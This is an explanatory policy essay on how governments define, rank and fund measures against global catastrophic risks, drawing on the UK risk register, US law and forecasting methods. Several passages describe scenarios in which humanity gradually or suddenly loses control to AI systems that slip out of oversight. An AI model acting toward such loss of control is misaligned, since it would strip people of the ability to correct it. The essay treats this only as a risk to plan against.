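# Government Policy Instruments for Global Catastrophic Risks and How to Prioritise Among Them

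## Global catastrophic risks and the means governments have against them

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, large asteroid impacts and the failure or misuse of advanced AI. Each is unlikely in any one year but could kill a large part of humanity. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or, in a wider usage, of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Governments can use laws, money, staff and information against these risks, but they never have enough to address all of them fully. They need to know what each tool can achieve and how to divide their effort among the risks.

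### What counts as a global catastrophe

In December 2022, the US Congress defined existential risk and global catastrophic risk in law by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a larger defence act. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to report on these risks every ten years. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and global catastrophic risk as the risk of "events or incidents" consequential enough to "significantly harm or set back human ...". Congress set no numerical threshold for "significantly". Under this wording, a collapse that left some people alive, however long it lasted, would count as a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

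Researchers often define a global catastrophe by the number of deaths. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, set the threshold at 5 billion, more than half of everyone alive. No event in history has killed that many. They use a death count because it goes straight into a calculation of each citizen's chance of dying. For existential catastrophe they follow the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes a permanent collapse with survivors but not a collapse from which people recover, even if recovery takes many millennia.

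The estimates depend heavily on the definition used. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, fifty times as high.

COVID-19 is hard to classify under the Act. The disease reached almost every community on Earth and killed millions of people, so the harm was global and significant, and the statute lists "severe global pandemics" among its example threats. Whether it set civilisation back is a matter of judgement. It falls short of the 5-billion threshold by a factor of more than a hundred. So does the influenza of 1918–19, which killed between 20 and 40 million people according to *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a Project Syndicate column by the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. In his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004),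 Posner dismissed natural pandemics altogether as too small, as Parson noted in a review, *The Big One* (2007).

Whether a regional nuclear war, between India and Pakistan for instance, meets the Act's definition depends on how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. Some climate researchers expect the smoke to cool and dry the planet for years and kill most crops, a global harm that would meet the definition. Others doubt that the effect would be so severe, and if they are right, the harm may be confined largely to one region. Either way, the war would probably cause fewer than 5 billion deaths. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate of 5.5 billion deaths from famine after a war between the United States and Russia, which have far larger arsenals, and Shulman himself expects fewer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a draft text for an American executive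 order, uses a national test instead, covering risks that "threaten the continued viability of the national community". A regional war could pass that test for the countries fighting it, even if the smoke had no effect on the climate.

The third case is a slow loss of human control to AI, in which companies, armies and ministries hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people can no longer take them back. This may cause no deaths, in which case the 5-billion threshold is irrelevant, and it doesn't cause extinction, so the Act's definition of existential risk doesn't apply. Even "events or incidents" fits badly, because the process might take decades and include no identifiable incident. The statute's separate definition of "threats" fits best, because it covers accidental dangers from emerging technologies and doesn't require an event. A permanent loss of control is clearly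 an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Survey figures don't always separate this outcome from extinction. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes either human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment.

A death threshold is adequate for calculations, but it would be a poor guide to what a ministry should watch, because it excludes the worst pandemics on record and the AI outcome that could happen without killing anyone.

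### Why governments prepare too little

Protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good, which means that no one can exclude other countries from its benefits and that one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. A country with 4% of the world's people pays the whole cost of its own measures, but only roughly 4% of the lives they save are in that country. Posner's column describes the resulting stand-off, in which small and poor countries hope that large and rich ones will pay, and the rich ones hold back to avoid rewarding free riding.

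People not yet born would gain most from preventing extinction, but their lack of a vote can't fully explain why governments spend so little on it. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending than governments now undertake, even if future generations are given no weight. If they are right, governments are spending too little even to serve the interests of living voters.

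Posner's 2004 book has a chapter on why so little is being done, which sorts the causes into cultural, psychological and economic factors, according to the table of contents on Powell's site. His later column explains the causes in more detail. Politicians serve short terms, and a once-in-a-century disaster has only about a 4% chance of happening in any given four years, so a leader who does nothing will usually get away with it. Officials at the centre of a government have too many matters to attend to and ignore whatever falls below some threshold of attention. Poor countries often have weak or corrupt governments that couldn't carry out sensible precautions. Most people find small probabilities hard to think about and round them down to zero. Posner's example of the result was NASA, which at the time spent $4 million of its more than $10 billion a year on mapping dangerous asteroids.

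These causes are plausible, but Posner did not measure how much each one matters. Parson thought the book made a persuasive case for taking its four main risks (asteroids, a particle-accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism) more seriously, but that its general method was thin and Posner applied it unevenly. The book's choice of risks has also dated. Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades of scientific advance away.

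There is good data on floods, storms and fires in the United States. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines county records of the presidential vote from 1988 to 2004, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. It splits the spending into relief, which is mostly payments made after a disaster, and preparedness, such as flood defences and firefighter training. From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

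The regressions compare each county with itself over time and control for nationwide changes in each year. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its coefficient was slightly negative (−0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, against +0.454 for relief), and even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.07, is less than a sixth of the relief effect.

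Yet preparedness was better value for money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on it reduced damage by about $7 within a single election cycle and by about $15 in total, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value each year. The standard error of the $7 estimate gives a range of about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Both figures are averages, however, and they concede that the next project a government funds is usually worse than the ones it has already picked.

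Voters rewarded disaster relief that went to individuals but showed no response to relief for collective purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether such payments would have made preparedness popular. Voters ignored even very large preparedness projects. They also ignored projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so the problem isn't only that one president funds a project and a later one gets the credit. Healy and Malhotra also raise, without testing it, the possibility that voters don't reward successful preparedness because they can't see the damage it prevented.

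A vivid disaster can change this for a while. California's voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, although experts had warned about the state's levees before the storm. In New Orleans itself, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, when a survey asked a slightly different question, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. Politicians can also overreact, and the two researchers suggest that airport security after the attacks of September 11 may be an example.

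All this evidence comes from presidential elections in one country, and the data end in 2004. There is also weak evidence that governments can make preparedness popular. The Democrats' vote share rose by 1.9% more in counties that took part in Project Impact, a federal scheme that brought local businesses and community leaders into disaster planning, though other differences between the counties might explain that. But floods are about the easiest disasters to build political support for preventing, because they recur and people remember the last one. A global catastrophe on the scale that Shulman and Thornley have in mind has never happened, so governments would have to act to prevent one without a disaster like Katrina to learn from.

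### The instruments

A policy instrument is a means by which a government changes what people, firms, agencies or other states do about a risk. The political scientist Christopher Hood classified these instruments by the government resource they draw on. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a summary from the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), lists four such resources. Nodality is the advantage of being at the centre of information networks. Authority is the legal power to command or forbid. Treasure is money and anything exchangeable for it. Organisation is a stock of skilled people, along with buildings and equipment.

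A second way to sort instruments is by the stage at which they act. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from spreading, and resilience lets people survive it and recover. The table combines the two schemes, with one example in each cell.

| Resource | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Mapping the orbits of large asteroids | Tsunami warnings by broadcast, telephone and siren | Campaigns that teach households what to store |
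| Authority | Safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens | Quarantine orders | A duty on power companies to hold spare transformers |
| Money | Grants for research on AI safety | Emergency funds for public health services | Payments to farmers who have lost their crops |
| Organisation | A space agency able to deflect an asteroid | Fire and rescue crews | Refuges from which survivors could rebuild |

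Some of these instruments are old and ordinary, such as the crop payments among the relief programmes in Healy and Malhotra's data. Others are proposals, such as the refuges that Shulman and Thornley discuss, which would do little for most people alive today. Many instruments combine different kinds of resources. For example, *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* recommends liability, insurance and a tax scaled to the danger of an activity. The tax requires legal authority and works through money.

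The cells also depend on one another. A quarantine order achieves little without staff to enforce it, and an asteroid map is useful only if somebody can act on the warning. The middle column, response, is difficult for AI because it depends on someone raising the alarm, and a slow loss of control might never include a clear moment to do so. Governments therefore have to rely more on prevention.

### Expected loss, and lists against portfolios

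To compare risks at all, a government needs a common measure. The standard one is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, takes a tsunami like the one that struck the Indian Ocean in 2004 and supposes that it comes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people:

1/100 per year × 250,000 deaths = 2,500 deaths per year

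That annual figure is the one to compare with the annual cost of protection. On this basis, Posner judges that warning systems and public education are worth their cost, but that moving people away from the coast would cost too much except in the most exposed or least valuable places.

The same calculation also covers disasters that nobody has lived through. Parson gives the expected toll from asteroids as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts. The actual number is zero in nearly every year, but the range includes Posner's figure for tsunamis.

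The method is only as reliable as its two inputs. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Posner's book, points out that economists can't work out the best allocation of money against a threat when nobody can estimate how large it is. The slow loss of control to AI is even harder to assess this way, because people disagree about its probability and its harm can't be counted in deaths.

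Even if a government has an expected loss for every risk, the size of a risk is a poor guide to where to spend. Priorities should depend on the marginal return, which is the reduction in expected loss that the next unit of spending buys. Suppose that two hypothetical risks, A and B, have expected losses of 10,000 and 2,500 deaths a year, and that $100 million would cut A by 1% or B by 20%. The money would save 100 lives a year if spent on A and 500 if spent on B, although A is the larger risk.

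The list could be improved by ranking projects by their returns instead of risks by their size. A portfolio goes further, because the government chooses all its actions together, with all the risks in view. A food reserve would help after either a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, since both could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, and an official who judges the reserve against nuclear war alone will undervalue it. The value of acting against one risk also depends partly on what the government has done about the others, because a person whom a vaccine saves from an engineered pandemic can still die in a nuclear war.

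## National risk registers and what they rank

A government that wants to choose its actions as a portfolio first needs to know which risks those actions should address. Many governments start from a risk register, a list of serious risks with a likelihood and an impact for each. The United Kingdom has published one since 2008. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It is intended for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, charities and public bodies.

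### How the United Kingdom scores a risk

Every risk has a lead government department, which handles the subject from day to day. The health department leads on pandemics, for instance. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on resilience policy, the lead department assesses the risk and is also responsible for planning, response and recovery. The people who know most about the subject therefore assess the risk, but their department will also be held accountable for how it handles that risk.

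The department first agrees a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and health and care services face much higher demand for several years. In the river flooding scenario, a two-week flood in a large urban area cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

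The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. The estimate falls into one of five bands. The last two columns of the table show each band as an annual chance, assuming it is the same every year.

| Score | Chance within the period | Per year, if the period is five years | Per year, if the period is two years |
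|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13% |

A cyber attack is therefore more than twice as likely in any one year as a flood with the same score, if both are at the same point in the band.

The impact scale also runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Departments consider harm to seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The overall score is based on the most severe of these harms. To keep the assessments consistent, officials at the centre of government have sent every department the same spreadsheet and guidance, according to an internal description of the method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence.

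Expert panels then review the results. The internal description lists ten groups, including one for cyber risks, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one for behavioural science. The panels now draw on industry, charities and universities as well as government, and each has an independent chair. Finally, officials plot the risks on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact.

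The assessment behind the matrix was never meant to be complete, although the matrix looks like a list of priorities. The Cabinet Office explained in its *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, that it looks for a representative set of risks from which to plan for common consequences. Many different disasters cut off power or fill hospitals, so planners can prepare for those effects without foreseeing the cause. This is a sensible way to prepare for emergencies, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing a particular one, because prevention depends on the cause.

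### The register of July 2026

The edition of 14 July 2026 contains 95 risks, 87 separate ones and eight linked scenarios. The 2025 edition had 89, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity. Defence Online (2026) reported that the government added seven risks, and that it removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the country had reduced its dependence on them.

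The guide names these seven additions:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

Press reports also count a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide doesn't list among the additions.

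Pandemics rank near the top of the register. The government gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance and a catastrophic impact. As the BCI notes, a failure of the water supply has the same two scores. The government raised the impact score for water failure to catastrophic this year, after analysis showed much more severe effects on essential services than it had expected. A national power cut is also rated catastrophic but much less likely.

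Most of the additions are far smaller. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure each have a 5–25% chance and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths. None of the seven is a global catastrophe under the American statute or Shulman and Thornley's 5-billion threshold. The only nuclear "miscalculation" on the published list is one that doesn't involve the United Kingdom or its allies. The government keeps some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version, so officials may have assessed a nuclear attack on Britain even though it isn't listed.

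It is hard to tell how much the ranking influences anyone. The government has put about £1 billion into health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion into a network of biosecurity centres, which is consistent with the high ranking of pandemics. But it might have spent the money after COVID-19 even without a register. The ranking seems to have a weak effect outside government. The BCI found that only a little over 40% of organisations use national or industry registers to look for new threats, and that 3.4% of the practitioners it surveyed named pandemics or other non-occupational disease as a top concern.

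### Acute risks, chronic risks and AI

The register covers acute risks, which the government defines as discrete, time-limited events that need a sudden emergency response. Chronic risks build up over years and gradually weaken the economy, security or the way people live. The Cabinet Office left them out of an earlier edition to keep the document usable for emergency planners. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers 26 chronic risks separately, under seven themes. Officials assess these risks with a different method, so they don't appear on the matrix.

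AI is treated as a chronic risk, though when it first appeared in the register in 2023, the government described its risks as both chronic and acute, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the document "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. Jones was a minister by the time of the 2026 update, which he presented to Parliament.

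In the 2026 guide, AI appears mainly as something that makes other risks worse. It can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. Departments must also show how chronic risks, including AI, affect each acute risk they own. This is better than treating AI as a separate subject, because a more capable attacker raises the likelihood of several listed risks at once. But this approach covers only what people do with AI and what happens to services that depend on it.

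In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister responsible, did not say whether it would. He replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, that it treats AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. The additions that the government announced in July do not include loss of control.

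There is a case for this arrangement, since the slow handover of decisions to AI systems fits the definition of a chronic risk well. A score would also require estimating the chance of the event within two or five years, and there are no past cases to count. But uncertainty hasn't kept other entries out. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government put the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere between 1% and more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Expert forecasts could supply a similarly wide range for AI.

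A sudden loss of control over AI would be an acute risk by the government's own definition, not a chronic one. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that two security agencies were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and more widely than the ones governments are designed to handle. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the country's AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

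The science department may well have a good scenario in its register, but hospitals and power companies that rely on the National Risk Register have no such scenario to plan from, and the public has no score to challenge.

### What a matrix hides

The catastrophic column has no upper limit. In the 2023 register it began at more than 1,000 deaths, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Suppose that two accidents each have a 0.1% chance of happening within five years, and that one would kill 2,000 people and the other 2 million. Their expected deaths over the period are:

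0.001 × 2,000 = 2

0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000

Both risks score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so they fall in the same cell of the matrix. A planner who sees only the matrix can't tell that one is a thousand times as large as the other.

The problem is much smaller elsewhere on the matrix. Each boundary on the likelihood scale is five times the one below it, and the "significant" impact band, just below catastrophic, also spans a factor of five, from about 200 to 1,000 deaths. Two risks in the same cell in the middle rows of that column can therefore differ in expected deaths by a factor of at most 25, if they are assessed over the same period. In the catastrophic column the difference has no maximum. The lowest likelihood band also has no floor, so the matrix is least informative about the rarest and worst events.

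A missing upper limit can also reverse the order of two risks. If a pandemic made half of Britain's roughly 70 million people ill and 1% of the sick died, it would kill 350,000 people. With a 10% chance of happening in five years, its expected loss is 35,000 deaths. Ord's figure for a full-scale nuclear war is about 5% in the next hundred years, or roughly 0.26% in five years if the chance is constant. If the war killed half the British population, the expected loss would be about 90,000 deaths. On these assumptions nuclear war is the larger risk, although it would sit two rows below the pandemic on the matrix. The fatality figures are illustrative, but other plausible figures would not move either risk, because both are already in the last column.

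*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. The results are worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more harmful risks tend to be less likely, and a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random.

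For example, suppose probability and harm both run from 0 to 1, and a four-cell matrix splits each scale at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both scales is rated "low", and one above 0.5 on just one of them is rated "medium". Suppose also that every risk's probability and harm add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on each scale is rated low and has an expected loss of 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. One with a probability of 0.15 and a harm of 0.6 is rated medium but has an expected loss of 0.09. Every medium risk here has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so an official who followed the ratings would rank each such pair in the wrong order.

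British officials avoid some of this trouble by using bands that grow by a factor of five, so that one step up on either scale multiplies the expected loss by about the same amount. This does not work within the catastrophic column, which contains all global catastrophes. For these risks, greater harm also tends to go with lower probability.

A finance ministry couldn't use a risk matrix to decide where to spend, even one with many more columns, because it doesn't show what a measure costs or how far it would reduce a risk. Without that information, nobody can calculate a marginal return. Cox made the same objection to using matrix categories to allocate resources. Officials could cheaply fix the coarse impact scale by publishing the estimated deaths and costs beside each score and adding bands above 1,000 deaths. Working out marginal returns requires a separate analysis of the available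 measures.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the single worst case

Britain had pandemics at the top of its national risk register for years before 2020 but was still not ready for COVID-19. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in her first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She found that officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had concentrated on coping with the consequences of the disease instead of preventing its spread.

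The two faults are connected, because a reasonable worst case describes a disaster that has already happened on a large scale. A department that takes it as given will plan for the sick and the dead, and may never ask whether testing, tracing or border measures could have kept the outbreak small. Hallett recommended that the government move away from single worst-case scenarios and assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, consider prevention as well as consequences, and analyse how several risks might combine.

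The government published its formal reply in January 2025 and has since issued an implementation update. The Cabinet Office acknowledges in its 2026 progress report that the old pandemic scenario was based on influenza. Officials have widened the scenario to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread, and have held the country's largest pandemic exercise.

The general method has changed less. The 2026 guide still presents the reasonable worst-case scenario as the basis for planning, although some risks now have linked variants. Keeping it is practical because a single demanding scenario gives every hospital and council the same target, whereas five scenarios for each of 87 risks would mean writing, scoring and updating more than 400. A compromise would be to use several scenarios only for the few risks where the cause greatly affects the response. The Royal Academy of Engineering's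 *Building resilience*, which followed a review of the classified assessment, makes a similar recommendation to use scenarios to explore uncertainty.

Combinations of risks remain a weak point. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, criticises British plans because they deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, rather than several that happen together or trigger each other. The committee also found a great deal of overlap among the government's many resilience plans. It asked for a single national strategy and a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). A risk matrix encourages planning for one emergency at a time because it shows each risk as a separate point.

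### The United States: a law about catastrophe and an order about infrastructure

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gave American officials a very different task from the British one. It required the Department of Homeland Security to provide expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The department also had to list possible threats, including very unlikely ones, forecast whether the overall risk would rise or fall in the next ten years, and explain what limits its ability to assess that risk. The first report was due within a year of the Act.

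Unlike a register that only scores risks, the Act links assessment to planning. The department must add an annex to the federal government's operational plans, with a strategy for keeping civilians safe and supplied in a catastrophe, and then test that strategy in an exercise.

RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each one, the researchers reviewed the evidence on how likely it is, what harm it would do, how the risk might change over the next decade and what could reduce it. Because they asked the same questions about every threat, they could also compare the threats.

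They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the coming decade. They attributed this to factors that affect several threats at once, including the speed of technological change, weak international coordination and the way one threat can make another worse. People can affect the likelihood of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but not how often supervolcanoes erupt.

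These findings are more useful for choosing a portfolio of policies than a risk matrix would be, because a measure that acts on a shared cause may reduce several risks. They are also much less exact than the estimates Congress requested. A review of existing research is limited by the gaps in that research, and the evidence on asteroids, which astronomers can count, is far better than the evidence on AI or nuclear war. The claim that total risk is rising is therefore partly a judgement.

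Separately, in March 2025, *Executive Order 14239* (Trump, 2025) gave the president's national security adviser 240 days, until 13 November 2025, to coordinate the development of a National Risk Register. The register must identify and quantify "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users". Officials are to use the figures to inform intelligence work, private and state investment and the federal budget, and to revise the register at least every four years.

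This is more ambitious than the British system in one respect, since a government needs quantities to set budget priorities and British officials publish only bands. But the order is about infrastructure, and its opening section gives cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as examples. It doesn't mention pandemics, nuclear war, AI or the 2022 Act. Officials could comply fully and still leave out most of the risks Congress had in mind.

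The order also doesn't require anyone to publish the register, though it does require a public National Resilience Strategy, which was due within 90 days, by 16 June 2025. That strategy is separate from the Act's, which concerns civilian survival in a catastrophe. An unpublished register could still guide federal spending, but states and companies couldn't use its figures to plan their own investments.

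Trump's order also directs officials to move from an "all-hazards approach" towards a "risk-informed" one, while the British government still plans for all hazards. Better figures on individual risks would help with prevention. But officials who judged each measure against a single risk would undervalue measures that help with several, such as food reserves.

### New Zealand and the choices behind a ranking

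New Zealand's government has traditionally kept its scored risk register from the public, which makes its assumptions hard to examine. In *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (2023), New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson studied how much such assumptions matter. Using a demonstration set of risks, they varied four choices that any national assessment has to make: how far ahead to look, how heavily to discount future harm, which scenario to assess, and which rule to use to rank the results. Each choice changed how the risks appeared, and so could change their order.

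A longer time horizon can move a risk into a higher British band even if its annual probability stays the same. An event with a 0.03% chance each year has about a 0.15% chance of happening within five years, which puts it in the lowest band. Over the 30 years that Congress chose, the chance is about 0.9%, which would put it one band higher.

Boyd and Wilson also found that national assessments omit almost all of the largest risks. They tested whether this might be reasonable by making assumptions that give such risks less weight, using substantial discount rates and counting harm only to people alive at the time. Global catastrophes still came out as far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest. This agrees with Shulman and Thornley's conclusion, but it depends on probabilities that, for most of these risks, come from expert judgement rather than records of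 past events.

They propose involving the public and outside experts before officials rank any risks. People would openly debate the time horizon, the discount rate and the choice of scenarios, using a tool that shows how each choice changes the ranking. Whether to look five years ahead or thirty is partly a question of values, unlike the likelihood of a nuclear war, which public debate can't settle. A department that chooses the time horizon privately determines much of the ranking without public input.

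## Estimating the chance of events that have never happened

Departments have to put risks such as an AI takeover or a full-scale nuclear war in a likelihood band, even though they have no past cases to look up, as they do for floods. Analysts base their estimates on the long-run frequency of natural events, extrapolation from smaller disasters, models of the chain of causes, and the judgement of experts and practised forecasters. Many published estimates combine several of these.

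### Counting natural events

Asteroid impacts leave craters and very large eruptions leave layers of ash, so scientists can count how many of each happened over millions of years. If an event happens once in T years on average, at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is 1 − e^(−t/T). When t is much smaller than T, this is almost exactly t/T. If an impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs happens once in 100 million years on average (a round number for illustration), the chance of one in the next century is about 100/100,000,000, or one in a million.

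This is the most reliable of the four methods, and astronomers can improve on it by tracking individual asteroids and predicting their paths. Volcanic eruptions are harder to estimate, because erosion removes old ash and nobody can forecast an eruption decades ahead. Even a perfect count of past events would give only their frequency. The number of deaths would depend on harvests, trade and food stocks. The long record is no use for dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics, because their absence in past centuries has no bearing on their likelihood in the coming decades.

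### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Epidemics have killed large numbers of people often enough that forecasters can start from the historical rate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes. In their write-up of the biological results, Bridget Williams and the institute report that teams most often put the historical rate of epidemics killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3–0.35% a year. Several teams calculated that this rate implied a 20–24% chance of another such epidemic by 2100.

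Most forecasters then lowered their estimates, citing vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease that already existed elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, a comparable disaster would need a new pathogen. Travel and ageing populations raise the risk. The teams listed these factors but often did not weigh them against each other.

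Estimating the chance of an epidemic that kills nearly everyone from the frequency of those that kill more than 1% of humanity takes a further assumption. A common one is that the frequency falls by a constant factor each time the death toll grows tenfold. If epidemics that kill more than 1% have a 0.33% chance a year, and each tenfold step cuts the frequency to a tenth, an epidemic that kills nearly everyone has a 0.0033% chance a year. If each step cuts it only to a third, the chance is 0.037%, eleven times as high. Too few severe epidemics are on record to tell which factor is right. The same factor also probably doesn't apply across the whole range, because a disease that kills most people in cities may never reach remote islands, and an engineered pathogen may not resemble past ones.

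### A causal chain for nuclear war

No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of the tournament's forecasters used the rule of three to set an upper limit on the chance of one. If an event has not happened in n years, its annual chance is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because any higher chance would make n years without the event less than 5% likely. In 2022, 77 years after Hiroshima, the upper limit was 3.9% a year. But an annual risk of 3.9% would mean about a 95% chance of such a war by 2100, so the record since 1945 rules out very little.

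Other forecasters counted near misses, such as false alarms and the Cuban missile crisis, and estimated the chance that each would have led to war. This method uses more of the evidence, but forecasters have to judge which incidents count and how close each came to war. Governments may also still be keeping some incidents secret.

A causal chain adds the steps that come after the near miss. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. The middle column gives a best guess for each link, and the outer columns give half and double that guess.

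| Link | Half | Best guess | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses per year | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a near miss leads to a nuclear exchange | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that the exchange becomes a full-scale war | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that the war kills over 10% of humanity | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Annual chance of catastrophe (the product) | 0.0025% | 0.04% | 0.64% |
| Chance over 75 years | 0.2% | 3% | 38% |

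A factor of two is a small error for any of these links, but four such errors in the same direction multiply to a factor of 16. The annual risks in the two outer columns therefore differ by a factor of 256, and a ministry could defend any estimate from a negligible chance of catastrophe to one just under 50%.

Errors can also cancel. If each guess is equally likely to be twice too high or twice too low, and the errors are independent, the product is exactly right in 6 cases out of 16 and wrong by the full factor of 16 in only 2. But the errors are unlikely to be independent here. An analyst who thinks leaders behave recklessly in a crisis will assign higher probabilities to both the second and third links. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, including any its author didn't think of. This one excludes a deliberate attack without a near miss, such as Russian use of nuclear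 weapons to avoid defeat in Ukraine, the scenario that the tournament's forecasters mentioned most.

The main benefit of a chain is that it can locate a disagreement. The median nuclear expert in the tournament gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 0.55% chance that they would cause extinction. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 4% and 0.074%. Dividing extinction by catastrophe gives the implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction:

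Experts: 0.55 / 8 = 6.9%

Superforecasters: 0.074 / 4 = 1.9%

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 2 on the first link and 3.7 on the second, which multiply to give the sevenfold gap on extinction. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what any individual believed. More of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about the effects of a nuclear war than about how likely one is. The institute reached the same conclusion, and found that people disagreed sharply about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

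### What the 2022 tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the full results in 2023. The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom specialised in one of the dangers and others in existential risk generally. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

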